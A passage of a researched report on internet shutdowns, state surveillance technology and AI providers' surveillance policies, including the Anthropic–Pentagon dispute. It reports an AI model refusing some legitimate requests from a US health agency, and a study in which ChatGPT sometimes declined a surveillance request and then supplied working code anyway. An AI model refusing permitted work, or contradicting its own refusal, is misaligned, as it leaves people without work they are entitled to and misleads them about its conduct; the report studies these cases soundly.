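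Critics first object that the shutdown lacked legal authority. Unwanted Witness found that no court had authorised it beforehand, the government had not declared a state of emergency, and the regulator never explained how it chose the essential services. Human Rights Watch says a blanket shutdown during an election can never be justified because it fails the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. The lawyer Michael Aboneka, who is suing over the blackout, writes that the UCC again cited a direction from the National Security Council (Aboneka, 2026, *Uganda's internet shutdown is a violation of fundamental human rights*).

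Ugandan courts have so far avoided the question. In October 2022 the High Court dismissed Unwanted Witness's case over the 2021 shutdown. The judge held that the Constitutional Court had already settled the matter in a case about the 2016 shutdown, and that public interest cases belonged in that court. He quoted an Indian test under which a suspension must be temporary, proportionate and no longer than necessary. The Facebook block, which has no end date, would be hard to defend under that test.

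Matovu (2026) reports in *Lawyers Challenge Internet Shutdown, Seek Shs100m Compensation and Data Refunds* that two lawyers petitioned the High Court in January 2026 against the UCC and three operators. The lawyers claim personal losses, which may help them avoid the rule on public interest cases. They would still have to persuade the court that the earlier ruling did not settle their complaint.

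### The worldwide count

Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar (95) and India (65) accounted for about half of them. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests and political instability with 64. Only 12 shutdowns, in eight countries, were related to elections, and 11 were meant to stop pupils cheating in exams.

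The total depends heavily on what counts as one shutdown. Iraq cut the internet nationwide 36 times during exams and another 16 times in the Kurdistan region, but these cuts count as six shutdowns, one for each exam period. Uganda's year-long block on Facebook counts as one. The total is therefore useful for comparing years, but a poor measure of how many people lost access or for how long.

Cloudflare reports far fewer shutdowns than Rosson and Anthonio. It saw no government-ordered shutdown in the first quarter of 2025 and one in the last, while they found that shutdowns were in effect every day of the year. Cloudflare looks for large falls in traffic, whereas Rosson and Anthonio also count blocks on single platforms (94 in 2025) and cuts in small areas, which barely affect national traffic. Their count also uses news reports and personal accounts, so countries with active local monitors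 may appear worse than countries without any.

### Tanzania, October 2025

Tanzania's shutdown was the only one that Cloudflare observed in the last quarter of 2025. It began at about 12:30 on 29 October, election day, as protests broke out over the disqualification of President Samia Suluhu Hassan's main challengers. Service came back after 26 hours, failed again less than two hours later, and returned properly on the afternoon of 3 November. The authorities made no statement when the outage began, according to the Internet Society's *Tanzania internet disrupted on election day* (2025).

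Security forces killed protesters during the blackout, but the number is disputed. Citizen Digital's *Tanzanian police warn against sharing images following deadly election protests* (2025) reports that the main opposition party says it documented hundreds of deaths, a toll the government calls hugely exaggerated. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the Nationwide Internet Shutdown in Tanzania* (2025) cites reports of as many as 700. The activist Maria Sarungi, quoted by Rosson and Anthonio, puts the number in the thousands. Tanzanians filmed the violence, and activists got some of the recordings out in small batches before the connection returned.

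On the night the internet came back in Tanzania, mobile phone users received a text message warning that sharing images that could cause panic might lead to treason charges, according to Africanews' *Tanzania partially restores internet access, warns against image sharing* (2025). A page that had gained thousands of followers by posting footage of the dead disappeared the same evening, and it is unclear who took it down.

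In early December, before another planned protest, police said they had been "closely monitoring" social media. Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania* (2025) reports that police had confirmed at least ten arrests over online posts since mid-November. Police accused one man of organising crime through a WhatsApp group. The US embassy warned that security forces were searching people's devices for political content.

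### Shutting down and watching

A government that could silence individual accounts would have less reason to cut off everyone. Uganda could not do this on YouTube. The site encrypts its traffic, so an operator can block all of YouTube but not a single channel. After the riots over Bobi Wine's arrest, the UCC reportedly asked Google to close more than 14 channels that it accused of mobilising rioters. In January 2021 operators blocked the whole site, and OONI suggests this may have been because Google had not complied.

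A shutdown also deprives the state of information, because people stop posting, but it may push them towards channels that are easier to monitor. ISS Today reports that many Ugandan journalists sent in their stories by text message during the blackout. Phone companies can read text messages, unlike WhatsApp messages, and Uganda's compulsory SIM registration identifies the sender. There is no evidence that the security services planned or exploited this.

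Ugandan officials also combined blocking with warnings that they could trace people who evaded it. A virtual private network (VPN) lets people reach blocked sites by sending their traffic through a server elsewhere, which hides where the connection comes from. In December 2025 the UCC's legal director told people who used VPNs to reach Facebook, "We see everything" (Ruhweza, *UCC cautions individuals using VPN to access Facebook*, 2025). After browsing returned in January, Nyombi said that the regulator could attack the devices of people who used VPNs to break the law, but that nobody would care about people who only wanted to contact their loved ones (Pulse Uganda, *UCC threatens to disable devices of VPN users*, 2026).

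The threat to disconnect people is credible, because an operator can usually see that a phone is using a VPN and can bar it from the network. The claim "We see everything" is much less credible, because the operator cannot read what passes through a properly built VPN. Tying a Facebook post to its author would take further evidence, such as a seized phone or an informer. The legal director said 1.5 million Ugandans were using Facebook through VPNs. The state could not prosecute that many people and had publicly announced no prosecutions, so the warnings probably depended on fear.

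Internet shutdowns in Uganda did not stop people from using VPNs. Sign-ups for Proton VPN rose 3,000% above their usual level as the internet returned, according to Tom's Guide's *VPN usage soars in Uganda as internet access returns* (2026). Users may still have been careful about what they posted, and many journalists told ISS Today that they had censored themselves.

Shutdowns also stop outsiders from documenting abuse. The Ugandan group Agora Discourse had teams around the country ready to report violations online, and its deputy leader told The Independent (2026) that the blackout made it really hard to observe the election. Rosson and Anthonio found that 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses. They counted abuses that happened during a shutdown and in the same area, but this overlap does not establish that the authorities cut the internet to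 hide them. In Tanzania the blackout mostly delayed the evidence, and later threats and arrests made it dangerous to share.

### What AI could change

Governments can shut down the internet or restrict access selectively without AI. For a shutdown, the regulator only has to send operators a letter, and their engineers cut the connection. Cloudflare cites reports that Iran limited most people to approved websites in 2026 and gave selected users "white SIM cards" with wider access. Officials could have drawn up the lists of websites and users by hand.

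To show that AI was making shutdowns more selective, investigators would need evidence that software had chosen whom to cut off. A contract for a system that scores phone subscribers would be a start, and an operator's instruction to disconnect numbers the system had flagged would be much stronger. Volunteers could compare phones on the same network in the same district. If only the phones of people who posted about politics lost service, that would show the cutoff was targeted, but not whether software chose the targets. OONI's charts group results by network, so this kind of blocking might look like an unreliable connection.

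AI might also make shutdowns less necessary. Evidence of this would be a government that stopped cutting the internet at elections and relied on software to find the people it wanted to arrest. Uganda has not done this. Its police had face recognition cameras before the 2021 election, but the government shut down the internet in both 2021 and 2026. If it left the internet on at the next election, due in 2031, a court ruling or pressure from business could explain the change as well as AI could.

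Monitoring would cost less than a shutdown, but it would not remove messages. The operators lost about $1.6 million a day in the 2026 blackout, while a small language model could read a million people's text messages for a few hundred dollars a day. China's censors can delete posts because the platforms are Chinese companies that must obey them. Tanzania's regulator had to ask Meta to restrict access to three Instagram accounts, and Meta did so. A government that wants to stop a video from spreading on election day may therefore still cut the internet, even if it can cheaply identify the person who filmed it.

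## Comparing countries: whether surveillance technology increases repression

Uganda put up thousands of police cameras and still cut off the internet during its next two elections. Georgia bought face recognition software, raised its fines tenfold, and the crowds in Tbilisi shrank. Neither case shows what the government would have done without the technology, because a government that buys surveillance equipment may be about to crack down anyway. Political scientists and economists have tried to separate the equipment's effect from the buyer's intentions by comparing many countries or cities before and after they bought it.

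### Huawei's customers

The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied 153 projects, together worth more than $1.5 billion, that Huawei carried out in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They examined whether governments then did more to block websites, monitor social media, shut down the internet or arrest people for what they posted. Autocracies did, but democracies on the whole did not, according to *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University.

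Governments might have become more repressive in those years with or without Huawei, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not have shown whether its projects had an effect. The study instead used generalised synthetic control. For each buyer, this method combines data from countries without Huawei projects into a synthetic country whose record matches the buyer's in the years before the purchase. If the buyer then shuts down the internet more often than the synthetic country, the difference is the estimated effect.

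An earlier paper, *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2022), gives effect sizes, though only for Africa. It examines 84 projects in 32 countries and measures repression with V-Dem's ratings, which come from country experts. For website blocking, Africa's autocracies averaged 0.60, about Angola's level, and its democracies averaged −0.87, about Senegal's.

The table shows the estimated rise in these ratings in countries where Huawei had committed at least $10 million in a single year. It includes estimates from synthetic control and from a phased comparison, which measures the change in each buyer country against the change in other countries over the same years. A question mark means chance alone would produce an estimate this large more than one time in 20.

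| Rating | Autocracies, phased comparison | Autocracies, synthetic control | Democracies, phased comparison | Democracies, synthetic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website blocking | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.13 (?) | −0.07 (?) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.47 | −0.16 (?) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.20 (?) | 0.06 (?) |
| Arrests for political posts | 0.10 (?) | 0.25 | −0.16 (?) | 0.00 (?) |

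All eight estimates for autocracies are positive. The largest, for website blocking, equals about two-fifths of the gap between Angola and Senegal. The effects were larger where countries received more money. When Carter and Carter counted every country that had received $500,000 or more, the synthetic control estimates were not clearly different from chance. Repression in one year did not predict Huawei projects in the next, which counts against the idea that governments bought them because they were already cracking down. Large-scale state violence hardly changed after the projects.

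One of the paper's claims looks wrong. Carter and Carter write that a 50% rise in Huawei's commitments in one year increased website blocking by about a quarter of the gap between autocracies and democracies. Their coefficient gives that result only if each unit of Huawei money equals 1%, which fits neither dollars nor the logarithm of dollars. A percentage rise is also undefined when the previous year had no projects, and most years had none. The estimates in the table do not depend on this calculation.

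The finding of "no effect" in democracies is much less certain than it sounds. Only three African democracies reached the $10 million threshold. The synthetic control estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a rise in shutdowns as large as the one in autocracies, and the phased comparison finds a larger rise. Carter and Carter call their findings for democracies preliminary. The global study covers more countries and also qualifies the result. CDDRL reports that democracies where elected leaders had weakened institutions, such as India, seemed more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media, but not more likely to use Huawei's equipment to block websites or arrest people.

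Hybrid regimes are hard to distinguish in these results because the researchers divided countries into two groups. In one of their checks, any African country with a score above zero on a scale from −10 to 10 counted as a democracy, which would include many governments that harass the opposition. The democracies in the study were therefore not all secure. Of the 20 countries that received the most from Huawei worldwide, only Costa Rica was rated "Free", the top rating given by the American organisation Freedom House. If the global finding is right, even flawed courts, newspapers and elections offer some protection against the misuse of this equipment.

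### Where the Huawei comparison may fail

Many Huawei contracts forbid governments from disclosing them. Some countries in the comparison group may therefore have bought equipment secretly. If they also became more repressive, the study understates the effect.

A government may also decide to buy surveillance equipment and arrest its critics at the same time. Checking whether repression came before the purchase would not detect this, because both would start together. The African estimates allow for protests, coup attempts and elections, but no dataset records what ministers intended. The experts who rate countries for V-Dem may also have judged a government more harshly after reading about its Huawei contract.

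The data end in 2017, the year before Uganda hired Huawei to install its police cameras, and most of the projects did not involve AI. Communications projects made up 60% of the value of the projects in Africa, and many of them supplied telephone and internet equipment that a government can also use for monitoring. The study is therefore better evidence about control over networks than about face recognition, and it provides no evidence about language models.

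### Buying in years of unrest

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected records of 1,636 face recognition export deals made between 2008 and 2021, using company announcements and news reports. Chinese firms made 250 of the sales and American firms 215. Autocracies and weak democracies together accounted for 44% of the Chinese deals and 24% of the American ones.

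When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese face recognition that year. This is a large increase, since these countries averaged 2.2 Chinese deals each over the 14 years studied, so the average chance of a deal in any one year was at most 16%.

Beraja and colleagues compared each country with itself in other years and allowed for changes that affected all countries at once. Purchases of Chinese face recognition did not rise before the unrest. Imports of other advanced Chinese technology and of American face recognition did not rise after it, and mature democracies did not buy more Chinese face recognition in years of unrest. These checks make it likely that unrest led governments to buy it.

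If unrest leads governments to buy surveillance equipment, the equipment's later effects are harder to measure, because unrest also leads governments to arrest people and restrict elections. Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less fair in countries that imported more of the equipment in years of unrest. They suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a move towards greater political control, and do not claim that one caused the other. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which supports their interpretation.

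The study measures unrest using software that classifies news reports, and the economists' examples include a headline about police in Laos arresting eight activists who were planning protests. If arrests count as unrest, some of the "years of unrest" are years of repression, and the study partly shows that governments buy surveillance equipment while they are cracking down.

The study's most striking figure has the weakest statistical support. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most in troubled years, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported the least. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five if imports had no connection with democratisation.

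Suppliers' own bans do not explain why American firms sold less to repressive governments. Three of the 23 American firms in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced bans on some sales of surveillance technology, the earliest in 2018. But before 2018 American exports had gone, if anything, even more heavily to mature democracies. Richer countries, most of which are mature democracies, buy more from American firms anyway.

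### Police software in Chinese cities

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares places within China, which removes differences between national governments. It matches police contracts for face recognition with news reports of unrest in each prefecture, an area usually centred on a city. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter.

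Police buy more face recognition software where there is more unrest, so a direct comparison could make the software seem to cause unrest. The economists therefore used thunder, rain and poor visibility, which affect whether people turn out and which officials cannot control. An algorithm selected the weather conditions that best predicted unrest in a prefecture, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The economists could then check whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition.

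A one-standard-deviation larger stock of police software reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. This does not mean that protests fell by a quarter after police bought the software. The result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the calculation. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott.

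High-resolution cameras made no clear difference without face recognition software. Where police had large stocks of both, the effect of the weather fell by half or more. This is the most direct evidence that AI makes the cameras more effective. Police who bought face recognition also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. In China, the software seems to have reduced the need for patrols while creating work for people who could check its results.

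Unlike the weather, police purchases are not random. A force that invests in software may also recruit informers or put more pressure on employers, and Beraja and colleagues could not measure everything it did. They did find that face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies had no clear effect, so the result does not simply reflect well-run local governments buying modern technology. Past unrest and local leaders' hopes of promotion did not explain it either.

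An effect found in China may be smaller elsewhere. According to Carter and Carter, the Chinese state has a face database covering every adult, and no opposition party or independent court can challenge how the police use it. Police in a hybrid regime usually have worse photographs and face more legal challenges. But their software may now be better than what the Chinese police bought, since the Chinese contracts date from 2013 to 2019.

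Unrest in China is also linked to purchases abroad. Firms that won police contracts after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. A foreign government facing demonstrations could then buy a product that a Chinese city had bought to prevent them.

### Six systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez tested whether the features that make an AI system useful for repression differ between types of government. They expected large differences. They followed six systems through ten stages, from the first idea to current use, using procurement notices, audits, leaked material and press investigations.

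| System | Where | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Police gave vague reasons for searches, so audits revealed little |
| Face recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding people on watchlists | Recommendations instead of a specific law, with wide discretion for officers |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants |
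| Lavender | Israel, used in Gaza | Proposing military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Flagging people as security threats | Singled out Uyghurs and combined medical, utility and location data |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Russia's 2022 biometric law exempts police and intelligence services |

The researchers found no clean division between democracies and autocracies. Both combined databases that officials had created for other purposes, left gaps in the law and relied on safeguards that users could ignore. In Moscow, people who had joined earlier protests reported that police arrested them before major holidays. By 2022, the metro's surveillance system had led to the detention of 141 residents over protests.

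Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared how the systems were built and run, not how much repression followed, so their finding does not necessarily contradict the Huawei result, in which the type of government mattered a great deal. Two countries with the same gap in their laws can treat protesters very differently. The comparison also looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work.

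The systems' fates differed more than their designs. Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after audits for bias, and officials cited results showing that it performed worse than the existing procedure. Outside evaluators had tested only SlimmeCheck and the British vans. The comparison is too small to prove that publishing test results stops bad systems, and the British vans remain in use and are spreading, but the Amsterdam case does show how a city came to reverse a decision.

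The comparison covered only six systems, its main search took a month in 2025, and it used only English-language sources. None of the countries is a typical hybrid regime, although V-Dem classes Russia, Georgia and Uganda as electoral autocracies. In the American case, *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that Flock Safety cannot detect abuse by its own users, and a vendor's promise to stop misuse has little value if the vendor cannot detect it.

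### What people give up

Unrest can fall because police arrested the organisers beforehand or because everybody else stayed at home. Interviews can distinguish the two more easily than statistics can. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe and describes chilling effects on both freedom of expression and freedom of assembly. This is consistent with the reasons protesters in Tbilisi gave for no longer attending protests.

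For *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, Stevens, Fussey and colleagues interviewed people in Zimbabwe who had been targets of state surveillance. They argue that treating surveillance only as a loss of privacy misses much of the harm. Their work also covers people who believe the state is watching them, whether or not it is. This matters for studies that count purchases of surveillance technology, because people can fear a camera that has never worked if they think it does, but will not fear a phone tap they do not know about.

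Interviews reveal motives but not how common they are. Researchers tend to find people who have already had trouble with the police, and they rarely have a comparison group living under the same government without surveillance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uganda new report details surveillance and spyware network* describes a report that covers Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and other countries and draws on documents and interviews with stakeholders. The report describes broad monitoring combined with spyware against particular people. Documents and interviews can show how surveillance affects journalists in several countries, but not whether it affects them more in Kenya than in South Africa.

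An independent data protection authority could in theory reduce some of this fear by inspecting the police and publishing what they actually do, but only if people trusted the authority. If it found extensive monitoring, its report might frighten people more.

### Isolating the data protection authority

None of these studies separates the effect of a data protection authority's independence from that of a country's other institutions. Carter and Carter attribute the difference between autocracies and democracies to transparency laws, independent media, elections and the risk that officials will be prosecuted. They do not test these factors separately or include data protection authorities among them. They could hardly have used their data to test the effect of these authorities in Kenya, Uganda, Nigeria or India, since all four countries passed their data protection laws after 2017.

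On this evidence, domestic institutions together probably affect how a government uses surveillance equipment, but how much the data protection authority contributes is unknown. A supplier assessing a customer would learn more from whether courts rule against the police and newspapers report on them than from whether the country has a data protection authority. Suppliers' own restrictions matter most where domestic institutions are weakest.

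A better study would follow countries that bought similar equipment and had similar courts and media, but whose data protection authorities differed. If the repression rating rose by 0.4 after a purchase where the government controlled the authority, and by 0.1 where the authority was independent and had power over the police, the difference of 0.3 would estimate how much an effective authority limits the increase. Researchers would have to record exemptions for security agencies as well as the authority's independence.

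Researchers would also need a record of the authorities' independence for every year, but Data Protection Africa's count of 16 structurally independent authorities covers only June 2023. They could not use the authorities' own findings to measure abuse, because an independent authority uncovers more of it and would make its country look worse than one where nobody investigates.

Suitable countries would be hard to find. Only 16 countries in the African Huawei data, 11 autocracies and five democracies, reached the $500,000 threshold, and dividing them again by type of data protection authority would leave very small groups. Governments also rarely change one institution at a time. Georgia abolished its data protection authority together with its Anti-Corruption Bureau, in the same months that it introduced prison sentences for repeat protest offences. If repression rises there, researchers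 will not be able to attribute the rise to the loss of the authority alone.

Comparing agencies within one country may work better than comparing countries. From 2027, when India's government can start exempting named bodies, researchers could compare an exempt agency with a similar one still under the law, before and after the exemption. They would need to know how many face recognition searches each agency had run, and the gaps in Georgian police logs suggest that such records may not exist.

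## What AI model providers detect, refuse and permit

Georgia's police kept incomplete logs of who had looked at which recordings, and no outsider could make them keep better ones. When an agency uses an AI model hosted on the provider's servers, it creates a second set of records that its government does not control. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published some of what it found in such records. These findings are useful evidence of how people close to security services use general-purpose AI, although OpenAI chose which cases to publish.

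### What the banned accounts asked for

According to OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), the company banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and to debug its code. The operators described the tool as collecting posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms and looking for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the results had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify these descriptions, and the operators had reason to exaggerate if they were selling the tool to officials.

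OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, used through Ollama, which runs downloaded models on the user's own computer. OpenAI therefore learned of the tool only because an operator wanted help with the code and the brochure. It could not tell whether or where anyone had used the tool.

Eight months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described more users who wanted help with paperwork. One asked for promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, were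 travelling. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and the second did not ask it to build anything.

Two other users asked ChatGPT to identify people. One wanted to know who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and the other wanted to know who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. Someone with a search engine would have done about as well. The AI agents described earlier, which matched anonymous forum accounts to real people, could do far more with the right data, so the weak answers in 2025 do not show what a current model could find.

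The third set of cases appeared in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which is mostly about covert propaganda. One group of users also asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, analyse videos and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT did not refuse, but it offered no ideas for collecting data. It wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, which was of little help because any database textbook contains the same information.

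In all these cases, ChatGPT did at most the office work that supported surveillance. OpenAI called its October cases a "limited snapshot" of individual users, which did not amount to large-scale adoption by institutions. Using ChatGPT to read a whole city's messages would leave a much more obvious trace, because the same instruction would arrive millions of times with texts the customer had plainly not written. The published cases show no such pattern. Either the agencies do that work on other models, as the first tool's code suggests, or OpenAI has not found or has not published such cases.

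### Why the published cases are Chinese

OpenAI linked the accounts to China through their operators' behavior. In the first case, the operators wrote in Chinese and worked mainland office hours, and the volume and variety of their requests suggested that people were typing them by hand. In June 2026, the operators used virtual private networks, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and they used Chinese police vocabulary, asking for risk assessments of protests and petitioners.

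A police analyst in Kampala would show none of these signs. OpenAI offers ChatGPT in Uganda, so the analyst would not need a VPN, and would probably write in English during the same office hours as other users in the region. The account would look ordinary unless the analyst typed something like "for the Uganda Police Force".

All the surveillance cases in these three publications concern China. Much of that may reflect real use, because China has a huge security bureaucracy and many private firms that sell to it. But OpenAI also chose which cases to publish. Its October publication covers only a selection of the accounts it had banned and explicitly focuses on China. The same publications promote "democratic AI" against a Chinese rival. That doesn't make the cases false, but it gives OpenAI a political reason to write about Chinese users and less reason to write about a government it hopes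 to have as a customer.

These publications don't mention Uganda, Serbia or Georgia, but that isn't reassuring, because they would look much the same whether ministries there used ChatGPT daily or never. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many accounts it has reviewed for surveillance, and how many it has banned, in each country.

### Why a request gives so little away

A user might ask an AI model for a program that collects public posts mentioning certain names, sorts them by topic and tone, and sends an alert when the number jumps. A chocolate company could use it to catch complaints about a bad batch, a health ministry to spot an outbreak, and an interior ministry to spot a protest march. The code is nearly the same for all three. The uses differ in the list of names and in what happens after the alert, and the request need not mention either.

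The travel-warning system would compare bookings with a list, as airlines do to detect fraud. OpenAI could recognise the proposal as surveillance because the user named an ethnic group and mentioned police records. A more careful user would have asked only how to match two tables and received a good answer.

Programmers normally split work into small pieces, which further hides its purpose. Someone who pastes an error message and asks why a program crashed may not say what the program is for, and may not know.

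Automatically filtering requests for help with state surveillance can produce mostly false alerts, as scanning a crowd for faces can, because the targets are rare. Suppose a million people ask a provider for help with software that gathers and sorts social media posts, and 100 of them work for a security service that wants to watch critics. A filter that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 10,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

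Checking 10,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take roughly 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one person, which a large company could afford. But a human reviewer looking at the same request often has no better evidence than the filter had. OpenAI partly addresses this by looking at groups of accounts and their habits over time, because people are less careful over several months than in a single message.

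Refusing too much also does harm. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners fixed this once they knew about it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The fix depended on knowing who the customer was, and a provider does not know this about most of its users.

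### Testing what ChatGPT will help with

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested whether ChatGPT would refuse surveillance requests. Between March and May 2026 they sent it 55 plainly worded requests through its public website and read every answer themselves. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the requests (60%). Its helpful answers rarely mentioned OpenAI's policies or suggested an approach that would protect privacy better.

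Reading the answers showed that some began by declining but then gave instructions or working code. A test that checked only the opening sentence would have recorded these as refusals.

The 60% figure applies only to this list of requests, not to surveillance requests in general, as Hussain and Vincent stress. They wrote the list to cover seven areas, including camera networks, the profiling of individuals and censorship. Some items are ordinary technical tasks that a shop or an airport might legitimately want, such as face recognition across several cameras. Others are hard to defend, such as a plan for hidden microphones in an apartment. A list with more ordinary tasks would have produced a higher figure even though ChatGPT was no more dangerous.

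SocialHarmBench, a set of 585 test requests about political harms in 34 countries, excludes any request that could be innocent. This gives a cleaner measure of whether a model refuses plainly abusive requests, but it doesn't test the ambiguous ones that a competent police programmer would send.

The requests also asked for short answers, usually a single paragraph, so the study does not establish that ChatGPT could take an agency from an idea to a working system. Coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps, would come closer, but Hussain and Vincent left them for later work. They did not compare the answers with what a search engine or a junior programmer would have provided. The difference may be small for a well-funded service, but a small police force without programmers might gain a lot.

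### What the usage policies cover

Providers tend to base their surveillance rules on consent. Anthropic's September 2025 policy barred customers from tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and from identifying content for a government to censor. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and required the company's approval for national security and intelligence work. Google's policy prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Anthropic has since published a 2026 version, so its rules may have changed.

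A rule requiring consent, if read literally, forbids a wiretap ordered by a judge because the suspect has not consented. Data protection laws solve this problem with exemptions for the police, and AI model providers solve it with special terms for chosen customers. Like a legislature writing an exemption, providers decide how far those terms relax the rule.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* formally applies to businesses that build products on its models, to customers who use Claude through cloud companies and resellers, and to people who use the finished products. A police force using a vendor's software built on Claude would therefore be subject to the policy, perhaps without having read it.

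The best-documented special terms are those Anthropic gave the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

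Anthropic trains the ordinary version of Claude to decline harmful requests, runs software that looks for harmful activity and can sometimes step in, and binds customers to its policy. The defence version, Claude Gov, has less protection. Its monitoring software gives each request a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court described the surveillance limit as "purely contractual". Anthropic would have had to learn of any Pentagon breach from someone else.

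The limit also would not have helped anyone outside the United States. It protected Americans, but the special terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence, which could include a Ugandan's or a Georgian's messages.

### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute over these terms began in autumn 2025. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to a senior official that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also believed that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

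On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy or commit sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

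Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It also said that, as far as the company knew, the two limits had never affected a government mission. If so, the dispute was over a use the department had not yet tried or had not mentioned.

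No other American company has ever received this designation, according to the entry for *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* in Clearinghouse's database of American lawsuits. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws.

The first court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quickly granted a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a measure until the court decides the case. Judge Rita Lin issued it on 26 March. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes the underlying dispute as one over who decides what an AI system can safely do, its maker or the department using it. In her final judgment on 27 August, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond what the law allowed. By then the government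 had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. The judge left the department free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, saying that it did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during an armed conflict (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department thought the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

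Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The government's appeal against the California injunction was also still open in October.

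### What the limit withstood

Anthropic kept its two limits and, if the September ruling stands, will lose the Pentagon's business. The California court protected it from a much larger loss. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the full set of measures would have cut Anthropic's revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Independent courts could not make the department buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but at least in California they could stop the government from inflicting this wider damage on the company for offering those terms.

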